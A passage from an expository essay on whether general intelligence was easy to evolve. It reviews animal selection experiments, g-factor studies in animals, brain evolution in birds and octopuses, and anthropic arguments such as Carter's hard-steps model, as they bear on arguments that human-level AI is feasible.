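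In 1949 Lloyd Searle gave Tryon's bright and dull rats a range of other tests, including different mazes, and found no general difference in learning ability. On some of the tests, the dull rats did as well as the bright ones or better. The bright rats were more strongly motivated by food, which was the reward in Tryon's maze, and less by escape from water. The dull rats seemed to be afraid of the maze's mechanical parts. Tryon had apparently bred for a combination of hunger, temperament and skill that suited his apparatus, rather than for general learning ability.

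This counts against the idea that selection for one task automatically improves everything, but it doesn't rule out a general capacity. Tryon selected on a score that many traits affect, and fear and appetite may have been the easiest of them to change.

### Guppies with larger brains

Researchers in Sweden later selected guppies, small tropical fish that mature quickly, directly for brain size. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the design. A brain can be weighed only after death, so each pair first produced at least two broods. The researchers then killed the parents, compared the weight of their brains with the length of their bodies, and kept the offspring of the pairs with the largest and smallest brains for their size. Repeating this in three separate stocks of 75 pairs gave three large-brained and three small-brained lines.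 After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9 per cent between the large-brained and small-brained lines.

The females then had to distinguish two symbols from four to find food, and the large-brained ones learned to do this better. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, by Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), defends this result against Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, who doubted that it showed a link between larger brains and better learning. Males did not show the difference, perhaps because food hardly motivates them. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, by Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), large-brained males learned the route through a maze faster when the reward at the end was a female.

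In the seventh generation, researchers gave 96 females a tougher test. The fish learned which of two options led to food, and the researchers then reversed the rule ten times. An animal can learn each new rule afresh, or it can grasp that the rule keeps switching and change its choice after one mistake. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that the large-brained fish learned and remembered better but were no more likely to adopt the second, more efficient strategy. Two generations earlier, the lines had differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons. The extra neurons apparently improved the fish's existing abilities without giving them a new strategy.

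Several kinds of learning improved, as one would expect if they share a resource, but temperament changed too. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, report that the large-brained fish had a more "proactive" personality. A bolder fish might do better in an unfamiliar tank without being a better learner, so the guppy experiments could have the same problem as Tryon's experiment with rats. The guppies were tested with different tasks and rewards, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

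Bushwick reports in *Bigger Brains Come at a Cost* that the large-brained guppies also had fewer offspring and smaller guts, by 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females. Larger brains helped females but not males survive among predators, according to *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped to develop the theory that brains and guts compete for energy, told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted to see similar experiments on mammals such as mice (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*).

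Later, the same group bred guppies for the size of the telencephalon, the front region of the brain. Its size changed substantially within four generations, while other regions changed little. Males with a larger telencephalon were better at swimming around a transparent barrier to reach food instead of bumping into it. So selection can enlarge one part of a brain more or less independently, which fits a mind made of separable parts. But the telencephalon does many jobs, and a larger one might help with all of them. Size also predicts performance poorly across species. *Inhibitory control in teleost fish* reports that ordinary guppies did about as well as most mammals and birds on a similar task with a transparent cylinder.

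### Flies bred to learn

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected for learning more directly in fruit fly experiments published in 2002. Flies could lay their eggs on either of two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. A few hours later, the flies had the same choice without the quinine, and the researchers bred the next generation from eggs laid on the jelly that had not been bitter. They varied which flavour contained the quinine, so flies benefited from learning and remembering which one was bitter but not from an inborn taste for one fruit.

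From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies were markedly better at avoiding the formerly bitter jelly. When the experiment ended after 51 generations, they learned faster and remembered longer than unselected flies. They also did better with flavours that their ancestors had never met, and later with a different task in which an odour warned of a mechanical shock. Unlike Tryon, Mery and Kawecki bred an ability that carried over to new cases. But every case required flies to connect a smell or taste with something unpleasant, so the results support a mechanism that can link different cues and unpleasant outcomes but is quite specific to that kind of problem. Like the guppies' brains, the flies' learning had a drawback, because larvae from the selected populations competed less well when food was scarce.

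The rats, guppies and flies all changed quickly because the founding animals already carried the useful variants. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* draws this conclusion from how fast all the guppy lines responded, and links the difference in brain size to the activity of a single gene. Over a few dozen generations, breeders mostly select among existing variants. They can test whether those variants affect several abilities at once, but the experiments are too short for the new mutations that human ancestors could accumulate over 240,000 generations after the split from chimpanzees. No one has bred an animal that took up a completely new kind of task, as people did with algebra.

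## Tests of whether animal abilities rise and fall together

Researchers can also look for a general capacity without breeding animals, by giving the same animals several different tests. If performance on all the tests depends heavily on one mechanism, the animals in which it works best should tend to score well on all of them.

People who do well on a memory test also tend to do well at arithmetic, spatial reasoning and analogies. Psychologists call these positive correlations the positive manifold and summarise them with a statistical factor called *g*, for "general". Over the past few decades, biologists have looked for the same pattern in animals.

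### What a g factor measures

*Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) reports four tests of wild magpies in Western Australia, with mozzarella as the reward. The birds had to learn which of two shades of a colour marked the cheese, remember over three days which of eight wells contained it, choose the larger of two helpings, and find cheese they had watched a person hide. The table gives the correlations between the tests. A correlation of 1 means two tests rank the birds in exactly the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

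| | Remembering a place | Learning a colour | Comparing quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning a colour** | 0.12 | | |
| **Comparing quantities** | 0.18 | 0.13 | |
| **Watching a person hide food** | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.06 |

Five of the six correlations are positive, but all of them are small enough to be due to chance. To extract a single factor from such a table, researchers usually look for the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation among the animals. For the 36 magpies that took all four tests, this total captured 41 per cent of the variation, which Blackburn and colleagues note is similar to the figure for *g* in humans.

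The similarity is misleading, because the percentage depends on the number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the best total captures a share of

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

Four uncorrelated tests therefore give 25 per cent, and correlations of only about 0.22 are enough to raise that to 41 per cent. Human intelligence tests usually have at least eleven parts, and with eleven parts, reaching 41 per cent requires correlations of about 0.35.

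The magpies' ability to find food they had seen someone hide contributed little to the general factor and mostly formed a second one. An earlier study of the same population used four tests that did not involve watching anyone and found a much stronger general factor, which explained 65 per cent of the variance in scores. Blackburn and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that social and physical abilities are separate in magpies, but they used only one social test, so something else about that test could explain the result.

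Even a strong positive manifold would not show that animals use a single method. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues argue in *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009) that a mind made of separate, specialised circuits can still have a general factor if some basic property of brain tissue affects all of them. The speed at which nerve fibres carry signals might be such a property. Separate abilities may also help each other develop, since a young animal with a good memory learns more from exploring. Nor would a lack of correlations show that animals use separate methods. If magpies used one learning mechanism for everything, but it worked equally well in every bird, it would cause no differences between their scores, and so no correlations.

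Correlations among individuals also differ from correlations among species. Suppose all the monkeys of one species score about 10 on two tests, those of another species score about 20 on both, and the small differences within each species are random. The species averages rise together even though the two scores are unrelated within each species. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) therefore uses *g* for a factor among individuals and *G* for one among species.

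### Individuals of one species

The best evidence for *g* in animals comes from mice. Louis Matzel and colleagues repeatedly tested mice on five kinds of learning, such as finding the way through a maze, telling smells apart and learning to fear a signal. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that the first factor in these experiments accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the variation. With five tests, that corresponds to correlations between tests of 0.2 to 0.3.

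The mice with high general scores were not simply stronger, faster or less afraid. Burkart and colleagues describe an experiment in which drugs that reduce anxiety made mice explore more but did not improve their learning. In another experiment, 29 mice practised tasks that strained their working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Their general scores rose, largely because their attention improved. This is better evidence for a shared mechanism than a correlation, because the researchers trained one ability and others improved.

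Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) object in *A Modular Mind?* that the mouse tests are essentially all spatial. That goes too far, since the tests involving smell and fear are not spatial. But in one study, mice that took extra maze tests showed a separate spatial factor in addition to the general one. Another experiment, with 60 mice and a different set of tests, found no general factor.

Banerjee and colleagues gave 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, 11 tests ranging from reaching around a transparent barrier to telling quantities apart. Scores on every test correlated positively with a general factor. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.54, so the factor accounts for only 6 to 29 per cent of the variation in any one test. Ranking the monkeys by their general scores correctly predicted which of two would do better on a test 64.5 per cent of the time. About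 2 per cent of simulations with random data matched that rate.

Two research teams gave nearly the same tests to about a hundred chimpanzees each and reached different conclusions. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2010) needed two factors to describe the scores of 106 chimpanzees, one for spatial tests and one for a mixture of physical and social tests. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) found a general factor in 99 chimpanzees and estimated its heritability at 0.525, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about half the variation in general scores within that group. The results were stable when 86 of these animals repeated the tests two years later.

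Part of this disagreement comes from the statistics. Researchers can choose a first factor that accounts for as much variation as possible, or they can "rotate" the factors so that each test belongs mainly to one of them. Burkart and colleagues point out that the general factor in Hopkins's data seems to disappear after rotation. The heritability estimate doesn't settle the matter either, because different genes might affect different tests. To find out whether they do, researchers need genetic correlations between the tests, and most of the data on these come from humans.

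Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on learning pairs of pictures, remembering a colour for a few seconds, adjusting to a rule that kept reversing, and pecking quickly at a target. Pigeons that adjusted well also tended to have good memories, but fast peckers tended to have slightly worse memories. A general factor appeared only when the researchers left out the speed test. They had some reason to do this, because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. Even then, learning pairs of pictures contributed little to the factor. The pigeons ranged from 1 to 18 years old, and the older ones tended to peck more slowly and take longer to learn the pairs, so age alone could make speed and pair learning look related.

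### Unreliable tests and small samples

The choice of tests can determine whether a general factor appears. For *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018), van Horik, Langley and colleagues raised pheasant chicks under identical conditions and gave 31 of them nine tests. The nine tests together produced no general factor beyond what chance would explain. The researchers then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tests, and 14 of them produced a general factor. It explained 28 to 36 per cent of the variation, much as in studies that have reported *g* in other animals.

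Some of the nine tests differed only in their colours. In one, the chicks learned that green rather than blue marked the food, and in another that yellow rather than pink did. The correlation between scores on these two tests was −0.07, and it was 0.13 when the rewarded colour was switched. A chick's score barely predicted how it would do on the same test in different colours, so it is unlikely to be a good predictor of anything else.

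Unreliable tests make abilities look less related than they are. The reliability of a test is the correlation between two runs of it with the same animals. On the standard assumption that errors in different tests are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Two tests with a reliability of 0.3 can't be expected to correlate above 0.3, even if they measure exactly the same ability.

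In the broadest summary of the evidence, *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities and found an average of only 0.185. They consider this weak support for general intelligence and warn that factor analysis can mislead when researchers apply it incorrectly. Whether the support is weak depends on how reliable the tests are. With a typical reliability of 0.8, the true correlation is about 0.23 and they are right, but with a typical reliability of 0.3 it is about 0.62, which would be strong support. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (2018) reported consistent differences between individuals in a wide range of species, but how consistent they were depended heavily on what researchers measured.

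Poirier's low average also conflicts less than it seems with reports of a human-like *g* factor in animals. If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.185, the first factor still captures 35 per cent of the variation.

Most of the samples are far too small to detect such weak correlations. With 22 animals and a true correlation of 0.185, the observed correlation can easily fall anywhere from −0.26 to 0.56 by chance. A study would need about 230 animals to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. The pigeons' mix of positive and negative correlations is therefore about what one would expect whether or not they have a weak general ability.

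Motivation can instead make the correlations too high, because a hungry or bold animal may try harder on every test. Female marmosets and tamarins have often solved problems better than males, but in one study the males did just as well once the researchers accounted for attention. In the magpies, body weight, foraging and readiness to approach the apparatus did not predict the scores. But Burkart and colleagues found that studies of *g* in primates had not checked for such influences as the mouse studies had. Some animals also refuse to take part, which can leave an unrepresentative sample. Only 31 of the 200 pheasants completed every test, and they may have been unusually bold or hungry.

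Burkart and colleagues add that learning can hide a general ability. Two animals may use the same capacity to learn different skills, which each then performs quickly and automatically. Chimpanzees from communities that use sticks as tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't. If a test battery measures such skills, the scores may be unrelated even though one learning ability produced all the skills. This is plausible, but it could be used to explain away any negative result. Burkart and colleagues therefore recommend testing animals with similar upbringings on basic abilities that depend less on past experience.

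Testing the same animals repeatedly would help to separate ability from luck when individual tests are unreliable. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* points out that researchers can't tell whether a low correlation means that two tasks use different processes unless they know how precise the tests are. In *EVApeCognition*, Sánchez-Amaro, Ebel van Wijk and colleagues (2026) have published 262 datasets from 150 studies conducted over 18 years at a research centre in Leipzig. Of the 81 apes in these studies, 78 took part in more than one, so researchers can now compare the same ape's results across many tests and years. However, 81 apes are still not many for detecting weak correlations.

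### Rankings of species

Comparisons between species show much stronger correlations. Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson (2006), in *Do Some Taxa Have Better Domain-General Cognition than Others?*, combined published results from nine kinds of laboratory test on 24 groups of primates. A single ranking fitted most of the results, with the great apes at the top. Banerjee and colleagues report that this ranking correctly predicted which of two groups would do better 85 per cent of the time, well above the 64.5 per cent for individual tamarins. (Amici and colleagues describe the 85 per cent as a share of the variation instead, which would make the two figures impossible to compare.)

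*The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland, 2011) compared 62 primate species using published reports of new behaviour, learning from others, tool use, extracting hidden food and deception, rather than test scores. One factor captured 65 per cent of the variation in these five measures, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.56 between them. The paper's ranking also agreed with Deaner's, which is impressive because the two methods have different weaknesses. A species might do badly in a laboratory because it dislikes being there, but that wouldn't reduce the number of tools it uses in the wild.

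Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, gave 36 species of mammals and birds two tests of self-control. In one, the animal had to reach food through the open end of a transparent cylinder instead of bumping into the side. In the other, after finding food in one place several times, it had to go to a second place where it had just seen someone put the food, instead of returning to the first. Burkart and colleagues compared these scores with Deaner's ranking for the primates that appeared in both studies. After they allowed for how closely the species were related, each measure accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the other. Without that correction, a few apes that inherited their abilities from one ancestor could count as several independent successes. But the cylinder test is not a good measure of intelligence on its own, because guppies do well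 on a similar one.

The correlations could be higher among species than among individuals even if general ability matters equally in both. A species average combines many animals, so much of the luck in individual scores cancels out. Deaner's comparison also covered primates from lemurs and their relatives to great apes, and a wide range of ability makes a common ranking easier to detect.

Amici and colleagues analysed individual scores, rather than averages, from 99 apes and monkeys of seven species on 17 tests. The tests covered self-control, memory, following food as it moved under cups, and choosing the right cloth or string to pull food within reach. General differences between species accounted for 17 per cent of the variation, and species differences limited to one kind of test accounted for another 17 per cent. Spider monkeys were especially good at the cloth and string tests, and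 orangutans at self-control. The great apes did not do better than the monkeys overall. The remaining 66 per cent of the variation was unexplained, which is not surprising because some tests had only one or two trials per animal.

The study has a flaw, because different people tested different species. But when Amici and colleagues looked only at the three monkey species one person had tested, the differences specific to one kind of test still accounted for 13 per cent. So these species seem to differ about as much in their particular strengths as in their general level.

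Human children also have particular strengths. In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 two-year-olds with chimpanzees and orangutans. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at tests about space, quantities and causes, but they clearly outperformed both apes on social tests such as learning from a demonstration.

Amici and colleagues also suggest that separate abilities could rise together across species without a common mechanism. Life in large groups, for example, might favour both social coordination and reasoning by analogy. Burkart and colleagues reply that species face different problems, so they should have acquired different collections of abilities, which would not produce a consistent ranking of species. This reply is reasonable for abilities as specific as a bird's memory for where it hid its seeds, but weaker for the broad abilities in these tests, since most monkeys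 need memory and self-control.

### How brain parts grow together

Primates that rank higher also tend to have larger brains. Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington's *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (1995) suggests why selection for one ability might enlarge tissue that is useful for others. It compared 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores such as shrews. The size of the whole brain predicted the sizes of its main parts quite accurately, except for the parts that process smell.

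Finlay and Darlington traced this pattern to the way a brain develops. Neurons come from precursor cells that first divide many times. Different parts of the brain stop producing neurons at different times, in an order that is much the same across mammals. Suppose the precursor cells for one part double four times and those for another double eight times. If the whole schedule becomes a quarter longer, they double five and ten times, so the first part ends up twice as large and the second four times as large. Lengthening the schedule therefore enlarges the whole brain, but it most enlarges the parts that form last, including the cortex.

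If monkeys with a better memory for fruit trees had more offspring, and the mutations available to them mostly lengthened the whole schedule of brain growth, their descendants would have gained a lot of extra cortex. They could also have used some of it for handling objects or keeping track of other monkeys. Linked growth would also partly answer Hanson's worry that selection removes any part that isn't currently useful, because selection can't remove one part of the brain on its own if every mutation that shrinks it shrinks the others too.

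Robert Barton and Paul Harvey (2000), in *Mosaic evolution of brain structure in mammals*, showed that the parts of the brain are not tied together so tightly. Even after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain, the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex in primates, is about five times as large in primates as in insectivores. They also found that strongly connected parts had changed size together, independently of the rest. The guppies with the enlarged telencephalon are experimental evidence for such separate change. Amici and colleagues mention orangutans as a possible example in apes, because orangutans did so well at self-control and have a relatively large orbital frontal cortex, a region associated with it.

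Both findings can be true because the brains compared range from well under a gram in shrews to more than a kilogram in humans. Over such a range, overall brain size can predict the size of a part very well even if the prediction is off by a factor of five in some groups. That error is small compared with the whole range, but it could greatly affect what an animal can do.

If linked growth explains why abilities rise together across species, the brain need not use one method for all of them. A larger cortex could instead contain more specialised circuits. Burkart and colleagues doubt that explanation, because specialised skills often need very little brain tissue and a collection of them would not explain why general ability increases with brain size. But if the extra tissue was a by-product of selection for something else, animals could later have put it to many separate uses, even if each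 use needed little of it.

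## Intelligence that evolved separately, and the bias of being its product

Natural selection produced a general mind, but it may have needed an enormous amount of luck. If most lineages with suitable brains would eventually evolve one, there is probably a path of useful partial solutions for a blind search to follow. There may be no such path if human intelligence was a fluke, and our own origin would then be a poor guide to what evolution usually finds.

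### Arguing from evolution to machines

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses evolution to argue that people can build human-level AI. His premises are that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that, if evolution could do this, people can do it too before long (within centuries). Evolution had no intelligence or foresight, so people should be much faster. Chalmers considers objections such as that evolution needed supernatural help or "an enormous amount of luck". To make the disagreement explicit, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who credits human intelligence to extraordinary luck must reject the first. He still finds that premise plausible, but he doesn't estimate how lucky evolution was.

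In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution to the feasibility of AI. The "argument from problem difficulty" treats evolution's success as a sign that workable designs for a mind are not too hard to find, so engineers should soon find one by some method of their own. In the "argument from evolutionary algorithms", engineers rerun natural selection on fast computers, which would take an immense amount of computing power. They point out that the first argument needs separate evidence that engineers are good at such problems, and that anyone confident enough of this doesn't need to appeal to evolution.

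Both versions also assume that intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution. Under what Shulman and Bostrom call Non-hard Intelligence, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence.

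However, something can be easy to evolve without being compact. A collection of many parts could evolve easily if each part was useful on its own. A compact solution can also be hard to find, as in the twenty-switch problem, whose answer is very short.

Our existence doesn't by itself show that Non-hard Intelligence is true. People can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve only on a planet where it did, so they will find that evolution succeeded however unlikely this was. Similarly, someone who interviews only lottery winners can't learn the odds of winning from the fact that all of them won. The bias that arises when only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them is called an observation selection effect.

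### What our existence is evidence for

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. One approach is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers in their reference class, for example all intelligent beings. The other adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which observers should treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

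Suppose that the universe has a billion planets with life, that all civilisations have the same number of members, and that two hypotheses start out equally probable. On the easy hypothesis, one planet in ten produces a civilisation, which makes 100 million civilisations. On the hard hypothesis, one in ten million does, which makes 100. Under SSA, the fact that evolution produced us leaves the hypotheses equally probable, because on both of them every observer finds that evolution produced their species. Under SIA, the easy hypothesis becomes a million times as probable as the hard one, because it has a million times as many observers.

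Suppose we also discover clever animals on a branch of the evolutionary tree that did not lead to us. On the easy hypothesis, every civilisation shares its planet with such animals, but on the hard hypothesis only one in 100 does. The discovery therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the easy hypothesis by 100 under either approach.

| Evidence | Odds for the easy hypothesis under SSA | Odds under SIA |
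|---|---|---|
| Evolution produced us | 1 to 1 | 1 million to 1 |
| It also produced clever animals on a separate branch | 100 to 1 | 100 million to 1 |

SIA makes the argument from evolution very strong, perhaps too strong. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a believer in SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false, even if all other evidence made it a trillion trillion times as probable as its rival. SIA also implies that there are certainly infinitely many observers like us, provided this had any prior chance of being true. SSA avoids these results, but its answers depend on the choice of reference class. If the class contains only observers who know of clever animals on a separate branch, discovering such animals no longer favours either hypothesis in the example.

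Under SSA, the objection to the argument from evolution also requires a very large universe. If only a trillion trillion planets had life and the chance of intelligence evolving on each were one in 10^1000, there would almost certainly be no observers, so the existence of even one civilisation would be strong evidence against Hard Intelligence. For the objection to work, the universe would have to be vastly larger than the part we can see, which cosmologists cannot rule out.

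### Crows and parrots

The bias guarantees that we will find intelligence on our own branch, but it doesn't guarantee that we will find it on any other. This makes convergent evolution, the separate evolution of similar traits in different lineages, especially useful evidence. Shulman and Bostrom date the last common ancestor of humans and elephants to about 100 million years ago, and that of humans and crows to about 300 million.

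A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Christian Rutz and colleagues later found that wild crows of her species bend twigs into tools, so she may have been adapting an old habit to a new material. Ruhr University Bochum (2020) lists planning for the future and recognising causes among the abilities of ravens. Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot Alex learned to name colours, shapes and small numbers, and could tell her which property two objects shared. A captive cockatoo named Figaro bit splinters from a wooden beam to rake in nuts he could not reach. These feats show flexible behaviour, but feats by a few individuals can't establish that a species has a single general ability.

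A mammal's neocortex has six layers, with some nerve fibres crossing the layers in columns and others running along the layers. Bird forebrains look more like clusters of cells, and anatomists long saw no such pattern in them. In *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020) used polarised light to map the direction of the fibres, then traced individual connections with a stain. They found a small column-like circuit that repeats across the sensory areas, with long-range fibres connecting the columns to one another and to other parts of the brain. They studied pigeons and barn owls, according to Scientific American's *Bird Brains Are Far More Humanlike Than Once Thought*. Because pigeons have the circuit, it can't by itself explain why crows are cleverer than pigeons.

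The pattern is also missing outside the sensory areas, whereas in mammals it extends across the whole neocortex. Birds have a region towards the back of the forebrain with much the same function as the prefrontal cortex, which mammals use for planning and self-control. *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex* describes it as a functional counterpart that birds and mammals did not inherit from a common ancestor. This region lies in the part of the forebrain where Stacho and colleagues found no cortex-like pattern. Birds apparently manage much of their flexible behaviour without the layout that Byrnes takes as a sign of a uniform learning algorithm, though a different layout could still carry out a similar algorithm.

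Birds and mammals may have inherited their similar sensory circuits from a common ancestor rather than evolved them separately. In the 1960s Harvey Karten described matching circuits in the two groups and, according to *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits*, proposed that both had inherited them. Ruhr University Bochum's *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the bird brain* favours a similar reading of the 2020 results, in which both groups use a modified version of their last common ancestor's circuit. If so, observation selection could still hide how much luck it took for that circuit to evolve, because the ancestor was ours too.

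Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 addressed this dispute by studying how the pallium develops. The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain and includes the mammalian cortex. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña et al., 2025) compared matching circuits in chicks, geckos and mice, recording when and where the neurons formed and which genes were active in them. Neurons in corresponding positions in the circuits formed at different times and in different brain regions. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, developed in much the same way in all three animals, but most excitatory neurons, which activate others, had diverged.

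In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares these circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop differently. The comparison also fits because both kinds of wing are modified forelimbs, which the common ancestor already had.

In the other two papers, teams under Bastienne Zaremba and Nikolai Hecker also found that the inhibitory neurons of birds and mammals are closely similar, but their results for excitatory neurons were more mixed. Zaremba's team compared gene activity in chickens, mice and reptiles. Excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had changed little, while those in other parts of the pallium had diverged. Hecker's team compared the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in a cell.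 In one region of the bird pallium, the controls resembled those of neurons in the deep layers of mammalian cortex.

Birds and mammals share old cell types and genes, but seem to have evolved many of their sensory circuits separately. Similar genes don't guarantee similar organs. The eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies differ greatly in structure, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, such as PAX6, which their common ancestor already had. Birds' abilities are good evidence that evolution can produce flexible problem-solving in more than one way, but weaker evidence about what evolution needed to start with.

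### Octopuses

Octopuses allow a test with a much older starting point, since their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago. According to Shulman and Bostrom, it was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. They remember what they have learned, communicate by sight and use tools. Some carry coconut shell halves across the seabed and later assemble them into a shelter.

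Their nervous system is also organised very differently from ours. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms, and its central brain surrounds its gullet. An arm disconnected from the brain can still reach out almost normally. An octopus therefore solves some of the same problems as a crow or an ape with much less central control. It is clearer that intelligence evolved independently in octopuses than in birds, but the evidence that octopuses plan and reason is weaker.

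The evolution of intelligence in octopuses and birds does not rule out luck in the traits they and humans inherited from their common ancestor. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, and an obscure feature of the ancestral worm might have been essential for everything that came later. Earth's geology and the layout of the Solar System might also have been unusually favourable to all branches.

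A hard step could also lie between these animals and humans. Shulman and Bostrom draw an analogy with chess programs, which beat people at chess but are hard to adapt to other tasks. A crow's methods might likewise be impossible to build up into human ones. The absence of other living species with human-level abilities is only weak evidence that this step was hard, because humans have caused mass extinctions and occupy the niche that a rival would need. Convergence is the strongest evidence that the earlier evolution, from the first nervous systems to brains like those of crows and elephants, was not extremely difficult.

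### Carter's hard steps

The timing of our own evolution gives some further evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, which is roughly half of the Sun's 10-billion-year lifetime. He saw no reason for the pace of evolution to be related to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually took far less time to evolve than the Sun allows, we should have appeared much earlier, and it would be an odd coincidence if it usually took about the same time. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet has, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it evolved in time.

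His model assumes a series of steps, each of which can happen only after the previous one. A step is "hard" if it would typically take longer than the planet remains habitable. If it has a small, constant chance per year, the probability that it has happened by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*. For *n* hard steps in a row, the probability that all have happened is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Among the lucky planets that complete all of them within the habitable period *T*, the share that have finished by time *t* is therefore

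(*t* / *T*)^*n*

and the average time of step number *m* is *mT* / (*n* + 1). On average, the steps divide the habitable period into *n* + 1 equal parts, including the time left over after the last one.

With Carter's figure of 10 billion years, the best fit for humans is one hard step. Later studies suggested that the brightening Sun will end complex life on Earth in about a billion years. If the habitable period is 5.5 billion years and one billion remain, the best fit is four or five steps. Carter updated the estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Researchers introduced the same model in 1953 to describe cancer, where the steps are mutations. Robin Hanson and his co-authors note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that data on the timing of cancer have confirmed the power law.

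Hanson also devised an example with locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so success is rare. In one successful run, the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks took less time, but the three hard ones took about equally long, because any run in which one of them took much longer would have failed. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take about as long as the other hard locks in a successful run. The dates can therefore show roughly how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

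This rules out some versions of Hard Intelligence. With seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years still to go, only about 21 per cent of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did, and with hundreds of steps almost none would have. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step has happened since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If four hard steps before the last one were scattered at random over 4.5 billion years, the chance that any fell within the final 6 million would be about half a per cent.

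But one step could still have been astronomically improbable. Some kinds of luck also wouldn't show up in the timing. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only one design in a billion can evolve into a human-level brain, and whichever design comes first drives out all others. Human-level intelligence would then be extremely rare, yet its timing on the lucky planets would look normal.

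### How rare, and how sure?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) used Bayes' rule to turn Carter's reasoning into a calculation. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), of sexual reproduction and of human intelligence. They assumed almost nothing about how long each transition usually takes, initially giving equal probability to every factor of ten from roughly the time a bacterium needs to divide up to 10 billion billion years. They then updated these probabilities using the dates of the transitions and corrected for the fact that observers can exist only where all four happened in time.

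Before the calculation included the dates of the evolutionary transitions, it gave an 18 per cent probability that Earth's chance of producing intelligence was better than one in a hundred. Including the dates lowered that probability to 0.03 per cent, and raised the probability that Earth's chance was below one in 10^24 from 29 to 89 per cent. Without the correction for observation selection, the calculation would have implied that all the transitions were almost certain to happen within 100 billion years.

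These figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The dates rule out very fast transitions, but they fit a typical time of a trillion years about as well as a billion billion years, so the weight given to extreme rarity depends on the upper limit chosen at the start. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues justify allowing such long times by noting that if a transition needs *N* two-way choices to be right at once, its rate falls in proportion to 2^−*N*. This is the twenty-switch problem again, and it applies only if partial solutions bring no benefit. They suggest that human language might have needed such a rare combination of gene variants, but acknowledge that other researchers think selection shaped it gradually.

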